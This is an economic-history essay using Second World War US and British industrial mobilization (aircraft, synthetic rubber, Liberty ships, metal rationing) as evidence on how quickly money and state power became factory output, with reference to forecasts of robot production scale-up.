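# Second World War industrial mobilization as evidence on how fast money and state power become physical capacity

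## What a conversion friction is and how wartime production can measure it

Between 1938 and 1945 the United States and Britain turned a large part of their economies over to making weapons. Both governments paid for shipyards, aircraft plants and several industries that had barely existed before. They also took legal powers over who could buy metal and, in Britain, where people worked. Historians have studied these years mainly to explain the Allied victory, but the production records are also evidence of how soon a buyer with nearly unlimited money and the state on its side can get working factories.

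The people in charge of mobilization knew that money alone was not enough. In July 1940, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, said that for almost twenty years the army had had plenty of time and hardly any money; "today we have all of the money and no time" (quoted in Hacker 2025). *Arsenal of Democracy*, Hacker's study of the American mobilization, finds that planners and industrialists between the wars had expected it to take eighteen months, and that it took several years.

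The question has come back because people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence cite the wartime record. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, cites car companies' switch to making planes and tanks within a few years as a precedent for converting car factories to make robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, use wartime growth rates to project robot output. These forecasts rely on the idea that physical limits can be overcome within a few years if demand is large enough, so it matters which limits were overcome in the 1940s and how long each one took.

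### Kinds of friction

A conversion friction is anything that causes delay or waste when money is turned into working physical capacity, such as a shortage, a permit or a lack of trained workers. Delay and waste are separate losses, and a buyer in a hurry can often accept more waste to get less delay. The California Shipbuilding Corporation, known as Calship, saved time by laying the keel of its first Liberty ship (a standard wartime cargo vessel) in May 1941, while much of the yard was still under construction. That ship took 1.73 million hours of labour, while the yard's last Liberty took about 475,000. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, attributes a good part of the difference to those early months of building ships in a half-built yard.

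A lack of money is not a conversion friction. British factories made few weapons in the mid-1930s largely because the government ordered few, so their low output is weak evidence of how fast they could have made them.

The wartime cases involve five kinds of friction. The most obvious is the need for plant and machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. Putting up the building is often the easier part. Denain and Rivière, writing about modern factories, give more weight to installing precision equipment and proving that it works, developing the production process, and preparing workers to run it.

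The next friction is materials. Although the United States had enormous mines and refineries, Hacker counts steel, aluminium, rubber and energy among the industries that had to grow before weapons output could.

Legal permission and land cover everything for which a builder needs someone's consent, from the site to the form of the contract. Governments can waive many of these rules. Hacker lists antitrust prosecution, environmental protection and labour regulation among the policies that may have to yield to mobilization, and simpler contracting was one way to save time between the wars. But domestic politics continued to create obstacles even after the attack on Pearl Harbor, so an emergency can't be assumed to remove the rules.

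A plant can be short of workers or of the skills they need. The first production-model B-17 bombers from Boeing's Seattle plant each took about 71 worker-years for the airframe alone (the aircraft without its engines and guns). A plant that needs that much labour per aircraft cannot wait for enough fully trained craftsmen.

Outsiders tend to forget that design is a friction. A shorter article version of Hacker's *Arsenal of Democracy* describes weapons that government arsenals had developed between the wars with little thought for mass production. Manufacturers wanted to simplify them, and officers were often sceptical of the changes. An earlier and worse problem was that industry could not finish expanding until the armed services had decided what they wanted and how many. President Roosevelt did not ask for an estimate of total requirements until August 1941.

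These frictions overlap, and a factory can start only when the last missing thing arrives. Extra machine tools don't help a plant that has no aluminium. Removing one shortage therefore often exposes the next, and an overall growth rate reflects whatever was scarcest at the time but doesn't show what that was.

### The dates and the scale of the spending

Britain began to rearm in 1935, after its planners gave up the "ten-year rule", the assumption that no major war would come within ten years. The effort stayed small, and defence took 7 per cent of national income in 1938. According to Harrison (1988), *Resource mobilization for World War II*, the government held until March 1938 to the doctrine that "the course of normal trade should not be impeded", and for another year it planned for a limited war that would need no large army. The German occupation of Prague in March 1939 ended the idea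 of a limited war, and Britain was at war by September.

France's surrender in June 1940 left Britain and its empire to face Germany without a major ally for a year, and it changed the scale of American orders. In March 1941 Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the president supply arms to friendly countries without payment in cash. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and the United States entered the war. By then, according to Hacker, most of the new American munitions plants were already built and running. Measuring mobilization from Pearl Harbor therefore leaves out well over a year of preparation and makes the later growth look more sudden than it was.

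*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) puts the peak of American war spending at 42 per cent of gross national product, in 1943 and 1944 (45 per cent in 1944 at constant prices). The British peak was 55 per cent of net national expenditure, in 1943. Net national expenditure is a smaller total than gross national product because it leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out capital, so the real gap between the countries was probably somewhat narrower than 13 points. Each country made its largest shift in about two years. Britain moved 38 per cent of national income into war between 1939 and 1941, and the United States moved 31 or 32 per cent between 1941 and 1943.

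Weapons output followed a different schedule from spending. The table compares Harrison's spending shares with an estimate of munitions output published in 1946 by Raymond Goldsmith, a former head of economics and planning at the US War Production Board. Harrison's earlier article reproduces the estimate. Goldsmith valued every country's weapons at 1944 American prices, so inflation does not distort the growth. Each multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's.

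| Year | US war spending, % of GNP | US munitions, $ billion | US annual multiplier | UK war spending, % of net national expenditure | UK munitions, $ billion | UK annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2 | 1.5 | – | 44 | 3.5 | – |
| 1941 | 11 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 53 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 1942 | 31 | 20 | 4.4 | 52 | 9 | 1.4 |
| 1943 | 42 | 38 | 1.9 | 55 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 1944 | 42 | 42 | 1.1 | 53 | 11 | 1.0 |

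The lag is clearest in the British columns. Britain had made most of its shift to war spending by 1940, when the war took 44 per cent of national expenditure, but most of the weapons came later. Over the next three years, that share grew by a quarter while munitions output roughly tripled. The economy also grew by about a seventh, but this explains little of the difference.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time from the decision or order to usable output. It needs separate values for the first usable unit and for peak production, because the two can come years apart.

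Boeing's B-17 bomber is a good example because the US Army Air Forces documented the programme in detail. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* gives the dates. The War Department ordered 512 of the planes in July 1940. The Seattle plant delivered the first five in September 1941, reached 100 a month in July 1942 and 200 a month in May 1943, and peaked at 362 in March 1944. The lead time was therefore 14 months to first output and 44 months to peak output.

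Both figures depend on where the measurement starts and stops. Boeing had been working on the aircraft since the mid-1930s and had built 134 earlier versions of it, so measuring from the 1940 order leaves out the years of design. The plant began converting to a newer bomber, the B-29, in April 1944, so production peaked when it did partly because the customer wanted a different aircraft. With a longer run, the peak might have been higher.

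Calship started without a yard. Construction began in January 1941 and the first ship left in February 1942, between 13 and 14 months later, which is surprisingly close to Boeing's figure for expanding an existing factory. The planners' eighteen months looks like a reasonable guess at the time to first output in both cases, but it would have been more than two years too short for the B-17's peak output.

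### Annual multipliers and doubling times

The annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. It is easy to compute, but people find growth easier to picture as a doubling time, the time in which output doubles at a given rate. If output grows smoothly by a factor *m* each year, then after *t* months it has grown by *m* to the power *t*/12. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

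doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Denain and Rivière give annual multipliers for American fighter aircraft of 1.25 before the wartime surge in demand and 2.8 after it. For 1.25 the formula is 8.32 / 0.223, or about 37 months. For 2.8 it is 8.32 / 1.03, or about 8 months. The same aircraft industry went from doubling every three years to doubling in less than one.

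Extrapolating such a rate for long would be a mistake. American munitions output had a doubling time of under 6 months between 1941 and 1942, but two years later, at an annual multiplier of 1.1, the doubling time was about 7 years. Early multipliers are high partly because output starts from a tiny base, and in the American case also because many plants and workers had been idle. A falling multiplier could mean either that factories had reached a limit or that the military had ordered enough.

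The periods compared must also be the same length. Harrison's count of American combat aircraft starts in December 1941, with 1,400 that month, and gives 24,900 for all of 1942. At December's rate, a full year would have brought 16,800 aircraft, so the 1942 total was about 50 percent higher. Dividing the 1942 total by the December figure would wrongly suggest an increase of nearly 18 times. Aircraft counts also give a small fighter the same weight as a four-engined bomber, so values at fixed prices are preferable where they exist.

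### The learning curve

The learning curve is the fall in labour or cost per unit as the total number of units made rises. Theodore Wright, an engineer at the Curtiss-Wright aircraft company, described it in 1936. Each doubling of the total cuts the labour per unit by the same percentage. If the first aircraft takes 1,000 hours and each doubling cuts the hours by 20 per cent, the second takes 800 hours, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. The hours nearly halve over the first eight aircraft, but a factory that has made 1,000 must make another 1,000 to cut them by a further 20 per cent. The *n*th unit takes *h* × *n*<sup>*b*</sup> hours, where *h* is the hours for the first unit and *b* is a negative number, −0.32 in this example.

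This matters for growth because a workforce that needs half the hours per aircraft can make twice as many. At Boeing, the direct labour in a B-17 airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Mishina fits the standard curve to those figures and finds that hours fell by about 28 per cent per doubling. The price fell much less, from $242,200 for the first production bomber to $144,824 for the last, because materials made up most of the cost of an aircraft.

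The term "learning" implies that experience caused the fall in hours, but the B-17 figures give reason to doubt this. In December 1944, with production winding down, each airframe took 21,357 hours, well above the August figure. Under the simple curve, hours should have kept falling because the total number built was still rising. Mishina points out that while a factory is expanding, its total output and monthly output both rise over time, so statistics alone can hardly separate the effect of experience from that of scale.

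New machinery is another possible explanation. Thompson's 1997 paper found that investment at Calship continued long after the yard opened, and that learning explained almost nothing once this and a few other changes were taken into account. The published version, Thompson (2001), concludes more cautiously that estimates of learning change when the new capital figures are included, and that the yards gained part of their speed by building lower-quality ships.

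Wartime demand rose and then collapsed, which broke the usual link between cumulative output and the passage of time. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used this break to separate the effects of the two, drawing on monthly labour figures for ships, aircraft and vehicles and unit costs for more than 500 military products. They attribute about half of the average fall in cost to accumulated production and about half to a general trend that would have continued anyway, with large differences between products. The half attributed to production includes the effect of anything else that grows with output, such as research spending, so it is an upper limit on the savings from what workers and managers learned on the job.

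## Rationing metal and building a rubber industry in the United States

Within four months of Pearl Harbor the president had most of the legal power he needed to redirect American industry. A law of June 1940 already let him put army and navy orders ahead of private ones. The First War Powers Act, of December 1941, let him reorganise government agencies and sign contracts without competitive bidding. The Second War Powers Act, of March 1942, widened his powers to allocate scarce materials and requisition property, and made disobedience a crime. *War Production in 1944*, an official account of that year's output, still put the second act first among the government's powers over materials.

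It took far longer to settle who would use these powers. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman 1996), the first agency for planning a mobilization dates from August 1939 and the last one to supervise it from May 1943. The most important agency in between was the War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942. Its chairman was Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at the retailer Sears.

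The War Production Board could stop civilian production almost at once. Its *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942) lists orders in lettered series. M orders restricted the use of a material, and L orders limited or banned a product. Cars were the largest case. Manufacturers built almost 3.8 million of them in 1941, when officials were asking only for gradual cuts. An L order ended civilian production in February 1942, about nine weeks after Pearl Harbor.

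The order freed steel, rubber, workers and floor space, but car factories still needed a lot of work before they could make tanks. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, tested the board's monthly output figures for sudden changes in trend. Output of nearly every kind of munitions began to grow faster in January 1942. The exception was combat and motor vehicles, a category that includes trucks. The army could take trucks straight from civilian production lines, so truck output had not had to wait for new or converted plants.

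### Priority ratings

The government still had to decide which weapons would get the metal. At first it gave orders priority ratings, which suppliers used to know which customer to serve first. The ratings ran from A-1 down to A-10, then through B and C.

An invented example shows why this failed. A steel mill can roll 100 tons of plate a month. It has orders for 60 tons for destroyers, rated A-1; 40 tons for tanks, rated A-2; and 50 tons for barracks lockers, rated A-3. The managers fill the destroyer and tank orders, and the locker order waits.

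Next month the same three orders arrive. The officers buying tanks and lockers don't want the blame for a late delivery, so they have raised both orders to A-1. The mill now has A-1 orders for 150 tons and can still make only 100. If the locker order came in first and the destroyer order second, the lockers get their 50 tons, the destroyers are 10 tons short and the tanks get nothing. If the managers divide the steel in proportion, each order gets two thirds of what it needs, and a destroyer with two thirds of its plate cannot sail. The government can create a higher grade for the destroyers, but this works only until the tank office gets that grade too.

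According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, officials tended to give every contract an A-1, then the top priority grade. Prime contractors, the firms that dealt directly with the government, could rate their own orders to suppliers, and they also rated everything A-1. The grade became a "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 officials split it into ten steps, A-1-a to A-1-j. Later they added grades above it, up to AAA, which the atomic bomb project eventually received.

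Ratings had another defect that honest grading would not have fixed. They set the order in which firms were supplied but not the quantity, so a firm with a good rating could buy more metal than it needed and store it. A September 1942 staff study, included in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), found that inventories had grown since 1939 by more than the rise in sales could justify. It attributed the excess to the early belief that there would be enough of everything, the reliance on ratings, the armed services' misuse of them, and military loans that helped contractors stock up. Procurement agencies and manufacturers made things worse. According to HistoryNet, the agencies often signed contracts for far more than firms could make with the available materials, and the firms overstated their needs to get a larger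 share.

The board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, which it used for the second half of 1942. Each manufacturer reported its contracts and stocks, and the board decided how much of each material that firm could buy. Permissions now came with quantities, but the board had to process a huge number of forms covering a long list of materials, and the forms gave no production schedules. Officials could see that a firm wanted copper, but not when it would need it or whether it had already made more parts than anyone could use.

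The board and the armed services also fought over who would run the system. Thomas Blaisdell, one of the planning committee's three members, thought either side's scheme could work if somebody administered it properly. He criticized both sides harshly: "We have wanted to prevent someone else from controlling."

### The feasibility dispute

No method of rationing metal could have met every order in 1942, because the orders exceeded what the country could make. Two economists at the War Production Board estimated the excess. Robert Nathan chaired the planning committee, and Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, ran its research section.

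The committee started from the size of the economy. An analysis it considered in February 1942 put that year's national income at $105–110 billion and concluded that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction. For 1943 it estimated $60 billion, out of a national income of about $125 billion. In December officials had scheduled $27 billion of munitions for 1942, but new plans for ships, factories and aid to allies had since helped raise the total to $47 billion. Nelson decided that industry should try to produce the $47 billion anyway.

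By late August Kuznets had a fuller analysis. He used the recent growth in production to estimate how fast it could keep rising. The goals for 1942 now came to about $55 billion, but he expected the country to produce $45–47 billion at most. For 1943 he put the limit at $75–80 billion, while the goals, including whatever 1942 left unfinished, came to about $97 billion.

The committee conceded that a large target encourages effort, but objected that when factories have too many orders, firms finish the easy ones rather than an equal fraction of each. In the recent output figures, some simple items were already well ahead of schedule and many difficult ones were far behind. The likely result was plants without materials, components without their matching parts, and finished weapons without ships to carry them. Shortages of particular metals also suggested that the targets were too high. For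 the 18 months to the end of 1943, stated copper needs were about 20 per cent above supply.

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply organisation, was unimpressed by the estimates and replied that they should be hidden from thoughtful men. He also saw little use in the committee's proposed supreme council on production, which would have brought civilians into decisions about strategy. When the War Production Board took up the question on 6 October, Somervell admitted that the 1942 goals would probably be met three months late, but objected that new goals would mean recalculating the whole Army Supply Program. Blaisdell pointed out that by conceding a three-month delay, Somervell was admitting that the goals were too high.

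Somervell's doubts about the estimates had some basis. In six months the economists had raised their own limit for 1943 from $60 billion to at least $75 billion. Rising prices may explain part of this, but the revision was as large as the cut they wanted. They had a stronger case that the goals were too high, since even their most optimistic figure was well below them.

On 13 October the board resolved that the programme "cannot be achieved" and asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to review it. Nelson's memorandum to them put capacity for 1943 at about $75 billion and stated military requirements at $92 billion, or $97 billion with the carry-over from 1942. He suggested moving some deliveries into 1944, which would be easier for the services to accept than cancelling them. In November the Joint Chiefs cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion, 13 per cent below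 the stated requirements and almost 18 per cent below the total with the carry-over.

The cut could not be spread evenly, because the president himself had set many of the goals for aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies. Those goals came to about $49 billion. Kuznets calculated that keeping them intact within a total of $75 billion would leave $26 billion for everything else, where the existing goals were $48 billion. Most of the rest was equipment for the ground army, so Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, treats the dispute as the background to a key decision on the size of the armed forces.

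Later output suggests that Kuznets was about right. The War Production Board put munitions production in 1943 at $56.4 billion. Adding the entire wartime construction programme of about $17 billion, much of it finished before 1943, still gives less than $75 billion. The test is imperfect because the services had reduced their orders by then, but it gives no sign that $92 billion was ever achievable.

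### The Controlled Materials Plan

The planning committee had recommended in September that metal be allocated through the weapons programmes, with each buying agency passing its share down to its contractors and their suppliers. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board from military procurement, turned the idea into the Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942.

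The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* covered steel, copper and aluminium. Each claimant agency, such as the army, the navy or the Maritime Commission, told the board how much of each metal it needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave every agency a fixed amount for the quarter. The agencies then had to fit their programmes to that amount. Each agency divided its metal among its main contractors, and each share came with a number that worked like a ration ticket. Contractors passed the numbers on to subcontractors, and buyers gave them to the mill when they ordered metal. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Manufacturers of common parts with many customers got their allotments directly from the board.

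In the steel mill example, the navy would now get 60 tons and the army 40. The army could use its 40 tons for tanks or lockers, but it could no longer avoid choosing between them by calling both urgent. The choice passed to the people who knew most about what the army needed. Because the board now had less to decide, Landon-Lane and Rockoff see the plan as a retreat from detailed central planning. The board kept the old ratings for every other material.

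The plan was slow to start. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), it went into partial operation on 1 April 1943 and full operation on 1 July, by which time the number of claimant agencies had grown from seven to fourteen. Eberstadt's files on the plan deal almost entirely with staffing, so Landon-Lane and Rockoff suspect that the board could not find enough people who understood materials control and were willing to move to Washington. Nelson, who saw Eberstadt as a rival, had fired him in February.

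Monthly figures examined by Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that munitions output was already at 86 per cent of its wartime peak in July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Many historians credit the plan with the success of American war production, and Eliot Janeway's influential 1951 account noted that munitions output nearly doubled between 1942, without the plan, and 1943, with it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's tests found that output generally accelerated in January 1942 and, for most kinds of munitions, slowed in late 1943 or during 1944. Between those dates only ammunition sped up, in February 1943, before the plan was running. Goldsmith's annual figures also show the fastest growth in 1942, while the ratings system was collapsing.

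Unused steel allotments are further evidence that metal was no longer very scarce by the time the plan began. In the third quarter of 1943 the agencies passed on to their contractors only 93 per cent of the carbon steel they had received. Firms short of steel would not have let ration tickets go unused, although some of the remaining 7 per cent may have been emergency reserves. The agencies still claimed 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel for the fourth quarter, 27.5 per cent more than the expected supply. The board gave them 16.9 million, about 10 per cent more than it expected the mills to make.

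The timing rules out the plan as the main cause of the boom. The plan may still have helped, because preventing waste or keeping output from falling would not produce a jump in the figures. Agencies may also have started to trim their programmes once they heard the plan was coming. But the shortage eased for other reasons too. The Joint Chiefs had cut the programme, and the $17 billion of factories and bases that had been competing with weapons for steel was nearly finished. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that much of the early delay was the time needed to build plants. If so, better rationing in 1942 would have saved some metal and left fewer goods half-finished, but would not have brought the peak forward by much.

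### Synthetic rubber

Rationing was of limited use for rubber, because the United States produced almost none. Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled nearly all the plantations of Southeast Asia. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, estimates that the country lost 97 per cent of its supply. American factories had used 781,000 long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) in 1941, and the stockpile peaked at 634,000 in April 1942.

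Chemists already knew how to make a substitute for natural rubber. The general-purpose kind, which the Germans called Buna S, combines three parts of butadiene, a gas, with one part of styrene. American firms sold styrene commercially, but butadiene had no other use and nobody made it in quantity. The programme needed plants to make butadiene, plants to make styrene, and plants to combine the two.

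The synthetic rubber programme could have started much earlier. Oil, chemical and rubber companies brought preliminary engineering plans for 100,000 tons a year to Washington in August 1940, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, had to approve the money. He thought the danger was exaggerated and the plants were expensive. He turned the plan down in November 1940, cancelled the whole programme in February 1941, and agreed that May to a smaller one of 40,000 tons. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, builders had not started work on any butadiene plants.

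The War Production Board then raised the target almost monthly, to 400,000 tons a year in January 1942, 600,000 in March and 800,000 in April. Farm-state politicians wanted more of the butadiene to come from grain alcohol and less from oil, and Congress passed a bill to require it. Roosevelt vetoed the bill in August and appointed a committee under Bernard Baruch, who had run industrial mobilization in the First World War. The other members were the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

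The committee reported within five weeks. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, compared rubber supply with needs up to January 1944. The country had 578,000 tons in stock and could expect to import 53,000. Military and other essential needs came to 842,000 tons, with no allowance for private cars, so synthetic rubber had to supply the missing 211,000 tons. The plants under construction could produce 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943 if everything went well, but a four-month delay would cut that to below 200,000.

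The committee harshly criticised how the programme was run. Agencies had overlapping authority, one part-time adviser was handling the technical questions, and nobody had taken up a Soviet offer to share ten years of manufacturing experience. The committee asked for a single rubber administrator with full authority, and Roosevelt's government gave the job to William Jeffers, a railway president. The committee also wanted to end the arguments over chemistry. Several newer processes looked promising, but it advised against switching to any of them because another change of plan would lose more time than a better process could save. It recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and petrol rationing, even in places with plenty of petrol, to preserve the tyres already on the roads.

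The table shows rounded official figures for the output of all kinds of synthetic rubber beside Field's figures for total American consumption of natural and synthetic rubber.

| Year | Synthetic rubber made, thousand long tons | Annual multiplier | All rubber consumed, thousand long tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 8 | – | 781 |
| 1942 | 22 | 2.7 | 394 |
| 1943 | 232 | 10 | 489 |
| 1944 | 763 | 3.3 | 711 |
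| 1945 | 820 | 1.1 | – |

American Affairs reports even faster growth, from 230 tons in 1941 to over a million in 1945, a factor of more than 4,000. The 1941 figure seems to count only Buna S, and the 1945 figure is hard to reconcile with Field's total of 1.34 million long tons for the whole war. Denain and Rivière use an average multiplier of 4.65 a year for this case, but no single year's growth was close to that average. Output stayed tiny through 1942, jumped tenfold when the first large plants opened, and had almost stopped growing by 1945.

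According to Field's timeline, the first big butadiene plant started operating in February 1943, 13 months after the board set its first large target. Calship took about as long to deliver a ship from a new yard. The whole site at Institute, West Virginia, went up even faster. Builders started on the units for combining butadiene and styrene in August 1942, and the first rubber left the plant at the end of March 1943. At the peak of construction, almost 7,000 people worked there, around the clock and seven days a week.

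The government paid for 51 plants, at a cost of about $700 million, and private companies ran them. Running them cost about $2 million a day. Field puts the total cost, including two years of operation, at a little over $2 billion, as much as the atomic bomb project. He also argues that the country could have avoided all of it by buying rubber earlier. At the prewar price of 20 cents a pound, an extra stockpile equal to the wartime output of synthetic rubber would have cost about $600 million, plus $180 million for storage. This assumes that the price would have stayed at 20 cents while the United States bought more than a year's extra imports. Jones feared it would rise, although the growers had a good deal of unused capacity.

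### The same valves and heat exchangers

Butadiene plants needed boilers, pumps, valves, heat exchangers and stainless steel. So did refineries for high-octane aviation gasoline, and the navy needed some of the same components for the escort ships that protected convoys from submarines. The government could not simply give any of these programmes lower priority, because fewer cargoes would arrive without escorts, and bombers needed both fuel and tyres.

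The committee had predicted this. Conant and colleagues distinguished true shortages, where there is too little of a material for all essential uses, from shortages where there is enough but it doesn't reach the right place in time. They thought most American shortages were of the second kind and blamed the government's methods of distribution. They warned that unless materials reached the firms making equipment for the rubber plants, there would be no rubber to equip a mechanised army by the last quarter of 1943.

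Jeffers fought for the parts, but in early 1943 Time reported that he had to make do with 43.6 per cent of what he wanted. The Controlled Materials Plan could not have settled the dispute, because it allocated metal, not finished parts. Rubber and aviation fuel also competed for butylene, a refinery gas that could go into either. The committee had judged this conflict manageable if one authority oversaw both programmes. Jeffers never had that authority, because the petroleum administrator, Harold Ickes, bitterly resented the rubber programme's priority and sometimes got round it.

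The plants that made butadiene from oil were delayed most. Of the five large ones, the two smaller opened in the spring of 1943 and the three biggest only between February and August 1944. The three alcohol plants were all running by August 1943 and made far more than their rated capacity. By the end of June 1944, alcohol had supplied 321,000 of the 425,000 long tons of butadiene produced. Alcohol plants were simpler and needed fewer scarce components. Their raw material was also available quickly because, as Time explained, distilleries could readily switch to industrial alcohol. In January 1942 the War Production Board had ordered the whiskey industry to switch 60 per cent of its capacity.

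Field concludes that the planners should have chosen alcohol from the start, and blames Standard Oil of New Jersey, which designed the programme and wanted a market for its refinery by-products. Much of the evidence supports him, but the choice looked less obvious at the time because officials believed until the spring of 1942 that the country was short of alcohol. Oil was also cheaper in the long run, and it became the industry's main raw material after the war.

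Production of Buna S in 1943 was less than half of the planned 400,000 tons, roughly the committee's bad case. The army did not run out of tyres, partly because civilians drove less and the Allies put off the invasion of France until 1944. Field argues that a shortage of rubber helped make an invasion in 1943 nearly impossible. He estimates the extra rubber needed from the rise in consumption between 1943 and 1944, about 222,000 long tons, and finds that even emptying the stockpile would have left a shortfall of about 83,000 long tons. That rise is a crude measure of the need, and landing craft were also short. The official in charge of rubber said after the war that no military operation had been delayed for lack of it.

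Once American plants could make synthetic rubber in quantity, other shortages limited output. Mixtures of natural and synthetic rubber took up to a third more labour to process than natural rubber, and from January to August 1944 the capacity of the mills that mixed them limited output. A shortage of labour did so for the rest of that year, and a shortage of carbon black, a filler for tyres, in early 1945. In 1944 American plants made more synthetic rubber than the country's manufacturers used of natural and synthetic rubber combined. Some went to allies and some piled up, because heavy truck and aircraft tyres still needed natural rubber. The stockpile of natural rubber had fallen to 94,000 long tons by the end of the year.

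### How much earlier research helped

The rubber programme built a new industry to make an existing product. Germany and the Soviet Union were already making synthetic rubber on a large scale. Goodrich and Goodyear had developed their own versions before the war, and Standard Oil had acquired American rights to the German patents through agreements with the chemical company IG Farben. DuPont was selling neoprene, a more expensive type. The 13 months from the first large target to the first large butadiene plant therefore exclude many years of research, just as the B-17's 14 months exclude most of its design.

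The programme gives some idea of how much it helped to have an existing industry. Styrene was already a commercial product, and expanding its production caused no serious trouble. Alcohol was an established industry that needed a new customer. The delays were in making butadiene from oil. Standard's process for this had never run on a large scale, and most of the capacity came about a year later than the alcohol plants. Inexperience does not account for the whole delay, because the oil plants also needed more of the components that were in short supply.

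Guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, could not be produced quickly because the plants take four years to mature. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, recommended that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of it, but nothing came of his report. Congress voted the money in March 1942 and soon authorised a larger area than he had proposed, but farmers ploughed up most of the crop before it yielded much rubber.

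The United States had the research for synthetic rubber but wasted much of its head start. Edward Stettinius, the official responsible for raw materials, told Roosevelt in September 1940 that the plants would take 18 months to build. If Jones had approved them that November and the estimate had held, the first 100,000 tons of annual capacity would have been ready in May 1942, about a month after rubber imports stopped.

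## Liberty ships and the new American shipyards

The rubber programme wasted its head start. Merchant shipbuilding also had one, because Britain ordered emergency cargo ships in the United States before the American government had decided to build any for itself. German submarines were sinking ships faster than British yards could replace them, and in September 1940 a mission of British shipbuilders left for New York to order 60 ships. *Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf, 1990) describes how the mission toured American yards and found too few free slipways, the sloping berths on which workers assemble a hull, so Britain would have to pay for new shipyards as well as the ships.

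The mission signed contracts on 20 December 1940 for two new yards, at Richmond, California, and South Portland, Maine, and for 30 ships from each. Its partners included Henry Kaiser, who led a group of construction contractors on the Pacific coast. Richmond laid its first keel in April 1941 and delivered the *Ocean Vanguard* on 27 October, ten months after the contract. According to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*, workers at Richmond finished some ships before the builders finished the yard. Both yards completed their orders ahead of schedule.

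Emory Land, a retired admiral, chaired the US Maritime Commission, the federal agency for merchant shipping. He did not want ships like these for the United States because they were slow, and the country had been left with far too many obsolete ships after the First World War. In November 1940 he advised against building any new yards beyond the British ones, because he thought more yards would bring waste and disappointing deliveries. Roosevelt had decided otherwise by Christmas, and on 3 January 1941 he announced a programme of 200 ships. The Commission signed its first contract on 14 March. The Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore laid the first keel on 30 April, and the first Liberty ship was finished on 30 December.

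That is a lead time of just under 12 months to first output. Land had told the White House to expect 11 months for a ship of this type, so the official estimate of the start-up time was fairly close. The forecast of how fast the yards could build after that was much too low. Land expected 100 ships a year from 27 slipways, or fewer than four from each. In 1943 Kaiser's Oregon yard in Portland delivered 197 Liberties from 11 slipways, about 18 from each.

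The shipbuilding target kept rising because submarines were sinking so many ships. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021) puts merchant losses in the first half of 1942 at 6.4 million deadweight tons (the weight the ships could carry), equal to almost 600 Liberty ships. The Commission had planned to deliver 5 million tons in all of 1942. In February Roosevelt raised that to 9 million and ordered 15 million for 1943, and the Commission began building more yards and slipways.

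The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, compiled the figures in the table, and Bourneuf reproduces them. The delivery figures include tankers and other variants, but the building times exclude tankers and colliers.

| Year | Liberty ships delivered | Annual multiplier | Average days from keel laying to delivery, in the last month of production that year |
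|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2 | – | 236 |
| 1942 | 542 | 271 | 55 |
| 1943 | 1,295 | 2.4 | 42 |
| 1944 | 727 | 0.6 | 49 |
| 1945 | 144 | 0.2 | 106 |

The multiplier of 271 means little, because the first two ships were delivered only in December 1941. Deliveries of ordinary cargo Liberties peaked at 120 in May 1943, 28 months after Roosevelt's announcement, compared with 44 months for the B-17. Liberty deliveries fell after 1943 largely because the yards had switched to other vessels. Several were already building landing ships and small aircraft carriers, and from early 1944 others built the Victory ship, a faster cargo vessel with a turbine engine. The National Park Service's *Ships from the Home Front* gives a total of about 534 Victory ships.

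### From 236 days to 42

Most of the fall in building time came in 1942. The average was 241 days in January, 155 in May, 70 in September and 55 in December. By the end of 1943 it had fallen only to 42. New yards kept opening during this period and were slow to build their first ships, so an individual yard often improved faster than the average.

Some yards hardly improved at all. Kaiser's second yard at Richmond and a yard at Providence, Rhode Island, worked from the same drawings for the same customer, but the Richmond yard averaged 41 days per ship over 351 ships, while the Providence yard averaged 209 days over the 11 it built.

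Richmond's second yard set the famous Liberty ship speed record with the *Robert E. Peary*, which it launched on 12 November 1942, 4 days, 15 hours and 26 minutes after laying the keel. The ship was at sea for trials three days later. That time excludes the work done before the keel was laid. According to Bourneuf, workers had already done 152,000 feet of welding by then and had only 57,800 feet left for the slipway. They had built much of the hull in large pieces beforehand, so the cranes needed only 97 lifts, one every 69 minutes. Thompson calls the ship a publicity stunt and notes that the yard's next fastest took 25 days. The national average that month was 56 days.

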